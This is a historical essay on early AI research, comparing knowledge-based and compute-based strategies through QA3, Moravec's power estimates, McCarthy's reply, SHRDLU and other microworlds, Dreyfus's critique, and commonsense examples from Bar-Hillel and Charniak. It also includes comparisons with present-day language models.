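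Green also wrote that QA3 "becomes inundated" if it has too many possibly relevant facts. This is close to Lighthill's fear about large stores of knowledge, although Green wanted the approach to succeed. In one experiment, colleagues successfully used 300 statements, a small number by later standards, to suggest drugs for particular patients, and became convinced that they needed special methods for retrieving facts quickly. A PDP-10 would have made each step faster, but it would not have helped QA3 select which of the 300 statements to consider.

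### The General Problem Solver and chess

The General Problem Solver got further than QA3 with the Tower of Hanoi, but a person had to tell it which differences between the current situation and the goal to consider. George Ernst worked out what properties a good set of differences must have and found such a set for this puzzle. With Ernst's set, the program solved the four-disc version without considering any incorrect positions.

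Green compared this with telling QA3 which subproblem to solve first, which he thought could be called "cheating". He acknowledged that the General Problem Solver beat QA3 on some of the hardest problems, but noted that the General Problem Solver had to be tuned for one problem at a time. As with Michie's dominoes, a person supplied the decisive knowledge, because Ernst had first analyzed the puzzle more deeply than either program could.

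In chess, by contrast, a program that used little more than brute-force search held its own against more elaborate rivals. Lighthill had put the programs of about 1972 at the level of a county club player and credited this to their human designers. Most designers had assumed that a program must select a few promising moves, as people do. After a minicomputer did surprisingly well at the first American tournament for chess programs, some researchers began to wonder how much of this sophistication was necessary. James Gillogly, at Carnegie-Mellon University, wrote the brute-force program to find out.

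William Chase and Herbert Simon, psychologists at the same university, found strong evidence in 1973 that human chess masters depend on a very large and well-organized memory of patterns on the board. So knowledge could explain why masters beat the programs, while the programs could still improve by searching more. Chess suits brute force unusually well, since the rules are fixed, the program can see the whole board and it needs no other facts. QA3's users could not have copied Gillogly's approach, because each new subject added more facts to search.

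### POWER and KNOWLEDGE

In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky and Papert (1971) of MIT write that a typical theorem prover does a presentable job if the problem is simple and the program has a restricted set of facts. When researchers relax these restrictions, the program "grinds to an exponential stop of one sort or another". It can fail on an advanced theorem because it has too little knowledge, or on an easy question because it has too much.

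They described two strategies for improving such a program. The POWER strategy is to increase computational power in general, through new kinds of computer, better versions of resolution, better ways of exploring search trees and faster retrieval of stored information. These improvements are all "uniform", meaning they work the same way whatever the subject. The KNOWLEDGE strategy is to find better ways to express, recognize and use particular knowledge. On this view, a scientist solves a new problem mainly by drawing on an organized set of suitable facts, models, analogies and plans.

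Minsky and Papert favored knowledge. They doubted that very clever people owe their ability to superior general methods. Such people might instead have better knowledge about how to organize knowledge, and without it their thinking might be "little different from a child's". They offered no experiment to support this speculation.

Their example of an engineer is more persuasive. The engineer wants to know how a structure vibrates, and begins with an absurdly simple model in which every part is perfectly rigid and there is no friction. The equations give an impossible answer, infinite resistance at one frequency. A theorem prover could only accept or reject this result. The engineer takes it as a sign that the real structure has a resonance near that frequency, and builds a second model that includes damping. The second model is probably badly wrong at other frequencies, but the engineer knows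 this and uses it only near the resonance.

Much of the knowledge that leads to the solution, such as what an infinite answer usually means or how far to trust a simplified model, never appears in the final calculation. Theorem provers had an obvious place for facts about vibrating structures, but their designers had not made it easy to add advice about interpreting answers or trusting models. Minsky and Papert also wanted some of a program's knowledge to direct the use of the rest, and they rejected the idea of dumping everyday knowledge into a huge database without organizing it.

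As evidence that this could work, they cited several special-purpose programs, including DENDRAL and MACSYMA. DENDRAL had used knowledge of chemistry to cut millions of possible molecules to thousands, as Michie's table showed. MACSYMA, developed at MIT, did algebra and calculus with symbols instead of numbers. An early program for integration had searched by trying one transformation after another. Joel Moses, who became one of MACSYMA's leaders, wrote a successor that first classified the problem and then usually applied a method known to suit it, with little search.

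Both programs did expert work outside a toy domain, which neither QA3 nor the General Problem Solver had done. They are good evidence that specific knowledge can achieve what a uniform method cannot. But Minsky and Papert described the knowledge in such programs as deep and narrow. DENDRAL contained no knowledge of integrals, and adding more chemistry would not have enabled it to plan a trip to the airport. To reach broader intelligence, Minsky and Papert planned to build many small models of real situations and find ways to join them, which nobody had yet done.

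They admitted that their two strategies were caricatures, and that the real choice was a trade-off that nobody yet knew how to discuss. Researchers at the time could also properly test only one of the two strategies, because they could give a program more knowledge and watch it improve, but could not give it a million times more computing power.

### Moravec's estimate

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976), who was working on computer vision at Stanford, claimed that the computers used for AI were about a million times less powerful than a human nervous system. He called this gap a major distorting influence on the field and a reason for its disappointing progress.

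Moravec began with biology, noting that octopuses, birds and mammals had each evolved considerable intelligence separately. One octopus, faced with a lobster in a corked fishbowl, gave up several times, then came back and pulled out the cork. He inferred that intelligence need not be as hard to build as people assumed. He compared AI to aviation, in which early inventors struggled with weak engines, and wrote that "with enough power anything will fly." Once an aircraft has plenty of power, even a mediocre design can get off the ground, and its builders can refine the wings afterward.

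Moravec estimated the gap in two ways, the first based on vision. The human optic nerve has about a million fibers, so he treated its signal as an image of a million points. In the retina, a thin layer of cells performs a simple operation on the whole image, such as picking out edges. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as such a layer, so he assumed it performs about a thousand such operations on each image. At ten images a second, this makes 10,000 of these operations a second.

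He compared this with the KA-10, the PDP-10 model then standard in AI laboratories. A carefully written program took at least 10 seconds to perform one such operation on an image of 256 by 256 points, and would take about 160 seconds for a million points. The visual system was therefore 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast. He reduced this to roughly 100,000 because a computer might not need to apply every operation to every part of every image.

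His second estimate used information theory and covered the whole nervous system. He measured computing power by how many different states a machine could reach in a given time. In one microsecond, a KA-10 could execute one of 2<sup>5</sup> instructions, using one of 2<sup>4</sup> registers and one of 2<sup>18</sup> memory locations. That gives 2<sup>27</sup> possibilities, or 27 bits, so the upper limit is 27 million bits a second. But many sequences of instructions lead to the same result, because their order does not matter. After allowing for this, he arrived at 8.5 million bits a second.

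Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or does not and can change about once a millisecond, which gives 40 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits a second. He described this as about a million times the KA-10's maximum. Dividing his figure for the brain by the upper limit for the KA-10 gives 1.5 million, and dividing it by the corrected figure gives 4.7 million.

In practice, a researcher had even less computing power than this. Sharing the machine with other users cut it by a factor of about ten, and writing in a convenient language instead of machine code cut it by another factor of ten or more. Moravec estimated that someone running interpreted programs might have only 10,000 bits a second, which is four billion times less than his figure for the brain.

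These estimates depend on several guesses. Neurons might do more than switch on and off, and Moravec had to assume that evolution uses them efficiently. The measure also counts the states a system can reach, whether or not reaching them accomplishes anything, so a device that switched its components at random would score very well. The two methods agree too loosely to confirm each other in detail, but the gap is so large by either method that even a hundredfold error would leave the KA-10 far behind.

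Moravec expected the gap to close within ten years. The price of electronics had been falling tenfold every five years, and he thought mass-produced microprocessors would make it fall a hundredfold in the next five. In 1976 a million dollars could buy about a thousand small processors, each somewhat less powerful than a KA-10. He predicted that by 1986 the same sum would buy the equivalent of a million such processors. Much of the essay is a design for a network that would let so many processors work together.

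He wrote that many of his colleagues had suspected in the early days that their computers were too small, but later swept the idea "under the rug" because they could do nothing about it and feared that AI would seem impractical and lose its funding. He also accused influential researchers of snobbery for hoping to discover laws of intelligence like those of physics, when the problems might be ones of engineering and scale.

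### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy, in whose laboratory Moravec worked, wrote a page of comments within three weeks. His main objection in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) was that there was "no guarantee" that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision, even with a billion times the existing processing power (a thousand times more than Moravec had asked for). McCarthy also thought the computers of 1976 could already achieve human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough.

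Moravec had written that most AI problems had "known brute force solutions" that were merely impractical on current machines. McCarthy called this "simply false" and based his calculation on Moravec's own estimate of vision. If seeing requires a thousand operations on an image, and each takes 160 seconds on a KA-10, the machine could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the newer KL-10, the job would take about nine hours. So if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

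This is a good objection because it distinguishes a slow program from one that nobody knows how to write. A computer that is a million times too slow can still do the right calculation, given enough time and memory. Moravec could not produce the 44-hour demonstration because he did not know which thousand operations to perform.

But the same arithmetic also supports Moravec. A researcher who waits two days for each picture can try fewer than two hundred ideas in a year, and most of them will be wrong. With a faster machine, the same researcher could try thousands. Moravec himself wrote that more power would let people compare competing schemes by experiment. He saw computing power partly as a means of finding better methods, and McCarthy's objection does not apply to that claim.

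McCarthy conceded that the shortest path to artificial intelligence "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec wanted. They therefore disagreed mainly about what people would still have to discover once they had faster computers. McCarthy had the stronger case on search, since even a billionfold increase in speed would let an undirected chess program look only about six steps further ahead.

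### Computing power since 1976

The KA-10 was a fair choice as a typical research machine, but it was far from the fastest available. Moravec (1978) reported in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that the largest scientific computers were about a hundred times as fast. A new KA-10 had cost about half a million dollars, while the largest machines cost around ten million. Physicists and chemists used the largest machines heavily, but AI researchers mostly did not. His evidence was limited but suggestive. For example, a chess program won the 1977 Minnesota Open on a computer about twenty times as fast as earlier chess machines.

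His ten-year forecast failed. Moravec reported in *Power and Presence* (1998) that personal computers had reached about 100 million instructions a second (100 MIPS) by 1997 and cost a few thousand dollars each. The KA-10 had run at about 1 MIPS, so a million dollars' worth of personal computers would have equaled tens of thousands of KA-10s, only a few percent of the million he had expected eleven years earlier.

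By then he had also raised his estimate of the computing power needed. He compared the retina with newer vision programs and estimated that matching it would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS. That was a hundred million times the speed of the KA-10, a gap about a hundred times larger than the one in his original essay. Estimates of this kind can show that the early machines were small, but they would have been of little use to a researcher planning a budget.

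AI researchers did not benefit from most of the progress in computing. According to Moravec, the power available to a typical AI program stayed at around 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because spending on each machine fell as fast as the price of computing, from about $10 million in the 1960s to about $10,000 in the late 1980s. He noted that once the power began to rise in the 1990s, machines were "suddenly" reading text, recognizing speech and driving across the country. This fits his theory, but researchers had also changed their methods over those thirty years, and he had no way to separate the two effects.

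Current language models allow a more direct check. A typical model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight to produce one word or piece of a word, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations. A million KA-10s, each running a million instructions a second, would run a trillion a second in total. They could produce about five words a second, roughly as fast as a person talks, if we ignore the time they would spend communicating and the fact that a KA-10 took longer to multiply than to run a simple instruction. Their combined memory of about 260 billion machine words could also hold the weights.

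Training such a model takes far more computation. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models at 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in training, and leading developers have trained models above it. One KA-10 would need about 300 billion years to execute that many instructions, and a million of them would need about 300,000 years.

Moravec's figure was thus about right for running a system that converses on almost any subject, but far too low for creating one by today's methods. He had estimated only what an adult brain does from moment to moment, and left out the computing needed to find the right settings for such a system because he assumed that researchers with powerful machines would work them out. McCarthy was right to doubt the ideas of the time. Even with a million KA-10s, researchers at Stanford in 1976 would have had no weights to load into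 them, no practical way to train a large network with many layers, and too little digital text to train it on.

Knowledge alone might not have been enough for the early researchers to succeed. McCarthy's claim that a computer of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence remains open, since nobody has written such a program or shown that one cannot exist. But a KA-10's main memory held about 9.4 million bits, roughly the text of one long novel. Even a perfectly organized store of everyday knowledge would have had to fit into that space or be read from a slow disk, so the KNOWLEDGE strategy needed better hardware too.

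## Case studies: the blocks world and other microworlds

Minsky and Papert wanted to give programs more knowledge. Because nobody could write down everything a person knows, they proposed starting with microworlds. Much of the later argument over whether small successes could scale has been about the programs their students built for the blocks world.

### The plan for microworlds

Minsky and Papert described a microworld as a "fairyland", so simplified that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world, but they still valued such models. An engineer can use a frictionless model to find a real resonance, then replace it with a slightly better model. Minsky and Papert thought everyday thinking depended on simple models in the same way.

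They planned to build a collection of microworlds and "ultimately to learn how to knit them together". Each would be a small but complete problem solver, written so that other programs could analyze how it worked and use its crude solutions as plans for better ones. They suggested starting with stories for young children, because the programs of the time contained less knowledge about owning, giving, breaking and hurrying than any six-year-old had.

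They acknowledged that the everyday knowledge needed to get to an airport or change a tire could fill a small book, and that each new subject would fill another. They expected the additions to get smaller eventually, but not before a program had the breadth of knowledge that a child picks up in elementary school.

In one of Minsky and Papert's examples, a girl called Janet tells a child with a ball that it isn't very good and offers a lollipop for it. To follow this, a program has to know something about bargaining, owning, eating, persuading and pretending. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) reprints their catalog of the concepts involved, which has dozens of entries and ends with "Etc." Minsky and Papert conjectured that the full list was large but finite, and that additions would become harder and harder to find. The plan depended on this, because a limited number of microworlds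 could then eventually cover everyday life, whereas with an endless list each new microworld would create a need for more.

### How SHRDLU carried out a command

The most admired microworld program was Winograd's SHRDLU, which came to be about blocks partly by accident. Winograd told Vendelø, in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (2002), that Minsky had suggested children's stories, expecting them to be simpler than stories for adults. Winograd was not so sure, and colleagues were already building robot arms that moved blocks. SHRDLU's own arm and blocks were only pictures on a television screen.

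In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973), Winograd explains how the program handled the ambiguous command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". The user could want the pyramid that is on the block moved into the box, or the pyramid placed on the block that is in the box.

SHRDLU stopped at any word missing from its dictionary. Many dictionary entries used rough categories to choose between meanings. For example, a box contains a pyramid by holding it, while a stack contains a cube as one of its parts, so the program interpreted "contain" by checking whether the subject was a container or something made of parts. This method worked well in a world of blocks, where few words have more than two or three meanings.

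The grammar was a set of programs, one for each kind of phrase. The program for noun phrases first tentatively parsed "the blue pyramid on the block" as the description of an object. SHRDLU then checked whether that reading made sense before continuing with the sentence.

Winograd's program SHRDLU turned a phrase such as "a block that supports a blue pyramid" into a procedure for finding the object. Winograd thought of all language as a means of setting off procedures in the listener. For this phrase, the procedure was in effect to choose a pyramid, check that it was blue, choose a block, and check that the block supported the pyramid. If a check failed, the program went back to its last choice and tried another object. Trying every object was practical because the scene contained only five blocks, three pyramids and a box.

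The procedure consulted a list of facts such as (COLOR-OF B1 RED) and (SUPPORT B1 B2) and found no blue pyramid on a block. Because the list was complete, SHRDLU could conclude that none existed. The word "the" implied that the user had a particular object in mind, so this reading had to be wrong. The program went back and took "the blue pyramid" as the object and "on the block in the box" as the destination.

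SHRDLU's cleverest step was using facts about the scene to correct the grammar, and this depended heavily on the microworld. Someone who doesn't remember a cup on the kitchen table can't conclude that there isn't one, but SHRDLU could draw such conclusions about any subject on which it had complete information. When the user said that five blocks had earlier been to the left of the box, it replied that there had been only four, and named them. But when the user claimed to own the blue pyramid, it accepted this, because it did not have complete information about ownership.

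SHRDLU then had to move the pyramid. Its procedure for grasping an object checked whether the object was movable and whether the hand already held it or something else. If it held something else, the program set a new goal of getting rid of that object, which meant finding an empty spot on the table and moving the hand to the right coordinates. Because the hand was simulated, it went exactly where the program sent it and nothing slipped.

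SHRDLU kept a record of its goals, which let it answer questions about its behavior. When a user asked why it had done something, it named the goal that had led to the action, and if the user kept asking, it eventually answered "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO". But it could not examine its own procedures. When the user asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, it could not answer, because there was no example on the table. The user then told it to stack up two pyramids, and it tried and failed.

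### Winston's arches and Shakey's rooms

Patrick Winston, another student at MIT, wrote a program that learned the concept of an arch from four examples. It represented each scene as a network of objects and relations. Winston first showed it a brick resting on two upright bricks, labeled as an arch. He then showed it a similar structure in which the uprights touched, labeled as not an arch. The program compared the two networks and added a condition that the uprights must not touch. From another counterexample it learned that the uprights must support the top. Finally, Winston showed it an arch with a wedge on top. The smallest class in its memory that included both bricks and wedges was "prism", so it generalized the definition to allow any prism as the top.

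Few programs of the time learned as much from so few examples as Winston's did. But he had given it the concepts of contact, support and prism in advance, along with priorities that ranked support above color. He also chose the examples, and Minsky and Papert admitted that showing them in the wrong order could get the program "irreparably off the track".

The program's conclusion about columns depended heavily on the concepts it started with. It was given examples of columns with three blocks, then one with four. The smallest class it had that included both numbers was the integers, so it generalized to columns with any number of blocks. With a concept of "small integer", it would have drawn a narrower conclusion. In a microworld, a programmer can make sure that the smallest available class is a sensible one. This would be much harder with the thousands of overlapping classes that people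 use in everyday life.

Shakey, the robot at the Stanford Research Institute, used a real camera and moved through real rooms, so it avoided some of SHRDLU's simplifications, but its designers introduced others. They used rooms with plain walls, dark baseboards, even lighting and large, flat-sided blocks so that the camera could find edges easily. They also supplied a map and descriptions of what each action would change. Shakey's software checked during a plan whether the remaining steps still made sense, which SHRDLU never needed to do. The project ended in 1972, when its military funders stopped supporting it, so nobody found out how well the same methods would have worked in an ordinary office.

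### Attempts to extend the programs

SHRDLU could learn new words from its user, but only within its microworld. When Winograd defined a "steeple" as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, the program could recognize steeples and build one. The philosopher John Haugeland imagined offering it a squirt gun in exchange for a block. The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026) quotes the imagined dialogue, in which the word "trade" is missing from SHRDLU's vocabulary. The user defines a trade as a free exchange of property, but "free" is missing too, and explaining it requires "act", which requires "people". Unlike a steeple, a trade can't be defined using only the things on the table, because it depends on much of ordinary social life.

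Programmers who tried to extend SHRDLU itself also had little success. In a 1973 grant proposal quoted by Dreyfus, Minsky and Papert reported that several people had been adding features to the program, but that the work "has not gone very far" because the details of the original program were so complex. According to a proposal two years later, extending this kind of ability to larger worlds "has not proved straightforward". This is weak evidence about microworlds, because the explanation given in 1973 was that the program was hard to modify, which might have been true of a badly organized program in any domain. But Winograd had deliberately made grammar, meaning and facts depend on one another, so each addition may have required changes in several places.

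The record is clearer for computer vision. Adolfo Guzmán's 1968 program SEE separated line drawings of piled-up blocks into individual objects, using eight types of corner as clues to which surfaces belonged together. It could not handle shadows and did poorly when lines were missing. David Waltz then added three more types of corner. His program used a table of the few thousand ways lines can physically meet, and repeatedly discarded interpretations that did not fit their neighbors. It could tell whether a line was a shadow, a crack or the edge of an object with hardly any search.

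Waltz's program was a real extension, but it also shows the limits of such extensions. Both programs relied on corners where straight lines meet, so neither could handle curved objects. Winston at first called Waltz's work a model for studying other kinds of intelligence. He later conceded that understanding the real world would require a different set of basic elements from the set sufficient for blocks.

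Winograd recognized SHRDLU's limits early. In his 1973 account, he imagined someone saying they had dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke. "It" must be the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, but the bottle if they have asked for the furniture polish. A listener works this out from what tools and polish are for, and from what the speaker probably wants. Winograd wrote that SHRDLU's rules "touch only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge". He later called the programs of that period "brittle", saying they could deal with narrow subjects in artificially formal conversations but handled ordinary speech poorly.

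By the 1980s Winograd had left AI, partly under Dreyfus's influence. He told Vendelø in 2000 that he no longer believed that thinking about a dog meant activating something like a computer's symbol for "dog". He recalled that researchers at MIT had aimed "to build stuff and see what it did", and that nobody in the laboratory had studied statistics. He thought AI was still "missing the basic knowledge" that would make it a productive science, and expected that knowledge to come from biology. His remark about statistics has held up better than his forecast about biology, since language models came from training neural networks on large amounts of text.

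### Dreyfus's critique

In 1965, well before SHRDLU, Dreyfus objected to treating small successes as first steps. He criticized an AI anthology for defining progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the moon. The climber is closer to the moon, but he can't reach it by climbing higher trees.

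He thought that everyday problems, unlike games, have no fixed list of relevant facts. Someone betting on a horse can usually rely on its age, its jockey and its past performance. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and such facts sometimes decide a race. A program that considered every such possibility would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes miss the one that mattered.

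A second program might select what is relevant for the first, but it would need its own way of telling what matters, which might require a third program, and so on without end. In practice, programmers stopped this regress by choosing what was relevant themselves. For example, when Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a planning method for logic problems, they sorted its twelve operations by hand into eight essential and four inessential ones.

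Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the difficulty back to Plato, who wanted all knowledge to take the form of explicit definitions that anyone could apply, though his definitions still relied on people to understand the words in them. Aristotle noted that no formula settles how far a person can go wrong before deserving blame, because that depends on the particular case. Digital computers seemed to remove the need for such judgment because they apply rules to symbols automatically, but someone still has to decide which symbols fit a real situation. If programmers add a rule for deciding this, someone has to interpret that rule too.

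Everyday rules also have exceptions. A program might have a rule that people don't want to be given something they already own. According to notes from his 1998 lecture at the University of Houston, Dreyfus gave dollar bills, marbles and cookies as exceptions. These exceptions have their own exceptions, since a child who has too many marbles or an enormous cookie may not want more, although the Cookie Monster would still want another cookie.

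In an introduction he wrote in 1979, Dreyfus argued that a set of facts about blocks is not a small world, because a world is a whole made up of objects, purposes, skills and practices that give human activities their meaning. Children have a world with blocks in it, but "there is no such thing as a blocks world". He described the theater, business and mathematics as "local elaborations of a whole which they presuppose", not as separate small worlds. People who understand business, for example, already understand promises, money and other people. If microworlds were like this, they would already contain the everyday world and nobody would need to join them together. He concluded that because they are not, joining them would never produce the everyday world.

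Dreyfus's best example was ownership. Simon had pointed out that SHRDLU tested whether somebody owned a block by checking whether the block had the tag "owned". It could not recall how the owner had got the block, look for a receipt, or treat other people's property differently from its own. A programmer could add these tests one at a time, but each would bring in further ideas, such as buying, lending and stealing. Dreyfus went further and wrote that SHRDLU would not understand ownership unless it understood that a computer cannot own anything. This is less convincing, because whether a computer can own property is a question about law and custom, and a program could answer questions about ownership well whatever its own legal status.

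The regress argument is strong against programs in which people write explicit rules for every decision, but it does not show that every machine must fail. People also have to stop consulting rules at some point and respond to the situation, and a machine might do the same after enough training. Dreyfus accepted that an artificial agent was possible in principle if its parts were sufficiently like a human being's. But in 1965 he had classed everyday activities, including the use of natural language, as completely beyond digital computers. Language models run on digital computers, so he was wrong about language, although nobody built these models by joining microworlds together.

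### Papert's reply

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, answered Dreyfus's early papers at length and with little patience. The reply predated SHRDLU, so it could not address the later argument about worlds, but it did defend small experiments. Papert wrote that Dreyfus judged each experiment as though it were supposed to produce intelligence. Their purpose, Papert argued, was "to find the obstacles and difficulties", so running into them was not a failure.

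Papert compared AI with aviation. The first flight at Kitty Hawk lasted twelve seconds, but it mattered because the Wright brothers had found a way to control an aircraft. Early inventors had to build and fly whole airplanes, whereas later specialists could contribute without being able to do either. Papert thought Dreyfus was mistaking this kind of specialization for stagnation. Dreyfus had complained, for instance, that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block. According to Papert, the experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easy to program, and they cut the time to a tenth while Dreyfus's paper was in press.

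Papert replied to the racing example that people also overlook decisive facts. Anyone who is not superhumanly well informed will sometimes lose a bet that someone else wins. This answers the complaint that a program cannot consider everything, but it does not explain how people usually manage to consider the right things, which was the more important part of Dreyfus's argument.

Papert also objected that Dreyfus asked only whether computers could do something, never how well or with how much computing power. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged a game between Dreyfus and a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading of the sentence, but the game showed that it was unsafe to infer a permanent limit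 from a few early programs.

Papert expected a truly intelligent system to be very large, perhaps too large for one programmer with one IBM 7094 to build. If so, the failure of a small program would prove little about what computers could eventually do. Its success would also prove little unless there was reason to think the same methods would work in a large program.

### Simplification in physics and AI

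In the 1973 grant proposal that Dreyfus quotes, Minsky and Papert offered a more general defense, arguing that researchers in a new field have to simplify at first to isolate what they want to study. Physicists did this with great success. Dreyfus argued that simplifying works in physics because simple and complicated systems share the same basic elements and laws, and that nobody had shown this to be true of everyday understanding.

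Physicists can also usually work out how much a simplification changes the answer. A student can calculate the path of a thrown ball without air resistance, then add air resistance and compare. Minsky and Papert's engineer knew the frequencies at which each model was unreliable. SHRDLU's simplifications were harder to undo. Leaving out the color of the table mattered little, but deciding in advance which facts could matter removed a large part of the problem of understanding language.

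Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar objection from inside AI in the late 1980s. His *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) considers a program that has to work out how to reach some bananas and is given the fact that a person can stand on a chair. The program only has to search through a few facts to find the solution. A real robot would have to recognize a chair from any angle, with or without arms or wheels, and work out that it could be stood on. The researcher had already done this abstraction, which Brooks called "the essence of intelligence", before the program started.

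Brooks also explained why simplified surroundings could mislead even careful engineers. If a robot's vision system works only in evenly lit rooms, the designers of its other parts will come to depend on its clean results, and they may have to rebuild everything when the robot moves to an ordinary building. He therefore wanted researchers to start with simple robots in ordinary surroundings. One of his group's robots wandered around offices at MIT collecting soda cans.

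This objection applies more strongly to Shakey than to SHRDLU, which was a study of language. Brooks's robots coped with messy rooms but could not hold a conversation or make long plans, so his approach was also hard to extend beyond its original tasks. Language models have since learned to talk about chairs without seeing or touching one, which suggests that a system can acquire much everyday knowledge without a body.

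### What the demonstrations could show

Winograd demonstrated SHRDLU in a dialogue of 44 exchanges, and stated that the grammar contained no special patterns for it. The dialogue showed that a program could combine grammar, meaning and facts about a scene, using each to help interpret the others, and could work out what a word like "it" refers to.

The dialogue could not show how often SHRDLU would fail when strangers chose the sentences. Winograd warned that a program may succeed because its author picked a problem that some simple, special-purpose method can solve. It would have been fairly easy to get a better idea of SHRDLU's abilities by having twenty people type their own commands and counting the correct responses. To learn whether the method would extend, researchers could then have added new kinds of objects and activities, recorded how much work each addition took, and counted again.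 If each addition had taken less work than the last, that would have supported Minsky and Papert's conjecture about Janet's story.

A good score on new problems would not have been enough to show general ability if the problems were all of one kind. Thomas Evans's 1964 program solved puzzles made of simple shapes, in the form "A is to B as C is to which of these?" Minsky and Papert reported that it did about as well on standard tests as fifteen-year-old children. A fifteen-year-old who solves such puzzles can also do many other things, so the child's score tells us something about their general ability. Evans's program could solve nothing else and did not improve with practice.

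The same caution applies to impressive conversations with current systems. The Universe of Discourse describes a February 2026 conversation in which the language model Claude was asked to imagine a world of blocks and then offered Haugeland's trade. Claude replied that it had no way to accept a squirt gun but could add a big red block to the scene. This is a better answer than the one Haugeland hoped for in 1985, and SHRDLU could not have come close to it. But one conversation shows only that such an answer is possible. Finding out how reliable the ability is takes repeated trials on unfamiliar problems.

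Haugeland saw value in the microworld programs and credited Winograd and his colleagues with an important discovery, that the everyday world does not divide into independent fragments. This supports Papert's view that experiments can be worthwhile for the obstacles they reveal. The programs made this obstacle much easier to see, but a few stalled projects could not prove that it was insurmountable.

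## Examples from language: the commonsense knowledge problem

Researchers could also run into this obstacle without writing a program, by taking a sentence or story that any reader understands at once and working out what the reader had to know. Most of this knowledge was too obvious for anyone to think of mentioning, and no program had it. The difficulty of giving a program everyday knowledge and getting it to find the relevant part when needed became known as the commonsense knowledge problem.

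### The box in the pen

The best-known example comes from machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and is happy to find it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." For simplicity, Bar-Hillel allowed "pen" only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. Other languages almost certainly have different words for these, so a translator has to choose. Readers with good English choose the playpen, usually without noticing the choice.

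Nothing in the story rules out the writing instrument. The reader does that with a few unstated facts:

- A writing pen is a few inches long and very thin.
- A toy box is big enough to hold several toys.
- A playpen is big enough to hold a child, and so has room for a toy box.
- One object can be inside another only if it fits.
- The story takes place in ordinary circumstances, not in a fairy tale with giant pens.

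Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation. Weaver thought a program could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough words on either side, since a word in the middle of a book is unambiguous to anyone who has read the whole book. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who already know a great deal when they open the book. A machine could process every word of the book and still have no information about the size of a playpen.

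Recording which words tend to occur together would not help either. A program that links "pen" with "inkstand" would correctly choose the writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen". A programmer could add a special rule for boxes and pens, but it would be useless for the next example.

Specialized glossaries worked better. A biology glossary would have prevented the "cages of different fabrics" that ALPAC found in a machine translation, because the Russian word almost always means "cells" in a biology article. But Bar-Hillel warned that such glossaries are dangerous because they are usually right. When a word is used in an unusual sense, the machine produces a sentence that makes sense but is wrong, and a human editor has no reason to correct it.

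His colleagues usually asked why they could not give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". His argument for this is weaker than his example. He wrote that people know infinitely many facts, since anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. But, as he acknowledged, people do not store all these facts. A machine would not have to either, because it could store the number eight and compare it with other numbers when necessary.

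His better point was that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the same inferences as a person in the same circumstances. It is easy to compare the size of a box with that of a pen, but harder to recognize that size, rather than color or price, matters in this sentence.

Bar-Hillel admitted that he had "no idea how often" such sentences occur, and he was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occurred at all, a machine could not match a good human translator without an editor to check its work, so he wanted researchers to plan for people and machines to share the job.

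He also expected the last part of the job to be disproportionately hard. In his example, a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible combinations of English word meanings. If a program settles the meanings of sixteen words and leaves three possibilities for each of the other four, only 81 combinations remain. He thought those four words would take many times as much effort as the first sixteen, and that no amount of effort would settle some of them.

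### The kite and the piggy bank

Minsky had suggested children's stories to Winograd, who chose blocks. Eugene Charniak, another of Minsky's students, took the stories. *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension* (Charniak, 1972) proposed a model that answers questions about a story by relating it to knowledge of the world. Minsky recalls in *The Society of Mind* (section *25.6 The Frame Idea*) that Charniak spent at least a year thinking about one story, in which a child wants to take a kite to a birthday party.

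Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, retells it. Jane gets an invitation to Jack's birthday party and wonders if he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound. Most young readers understand that Jane wants to buy Jack a kite and has no money. But neither "present" nor "money" appears in the story, so the reader has to supply the connection, using facts such as these:

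- Guests at a birthday party bring presents for the child whose birthday it is.
- A present should be something that the child will like, and many children like kites.
- People usually get kites from shops, which want money for them.
- Children often keep their money in piggy banks.
- The money is usually in coins, which rattle when someone shakes the bank.
- A bank that makes no sound is therefore probably empty.

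The list covers manners, taste, shopping and how small metal objects behave. Knowing the sizes of pens and boxes would hardly help a program understand this story.

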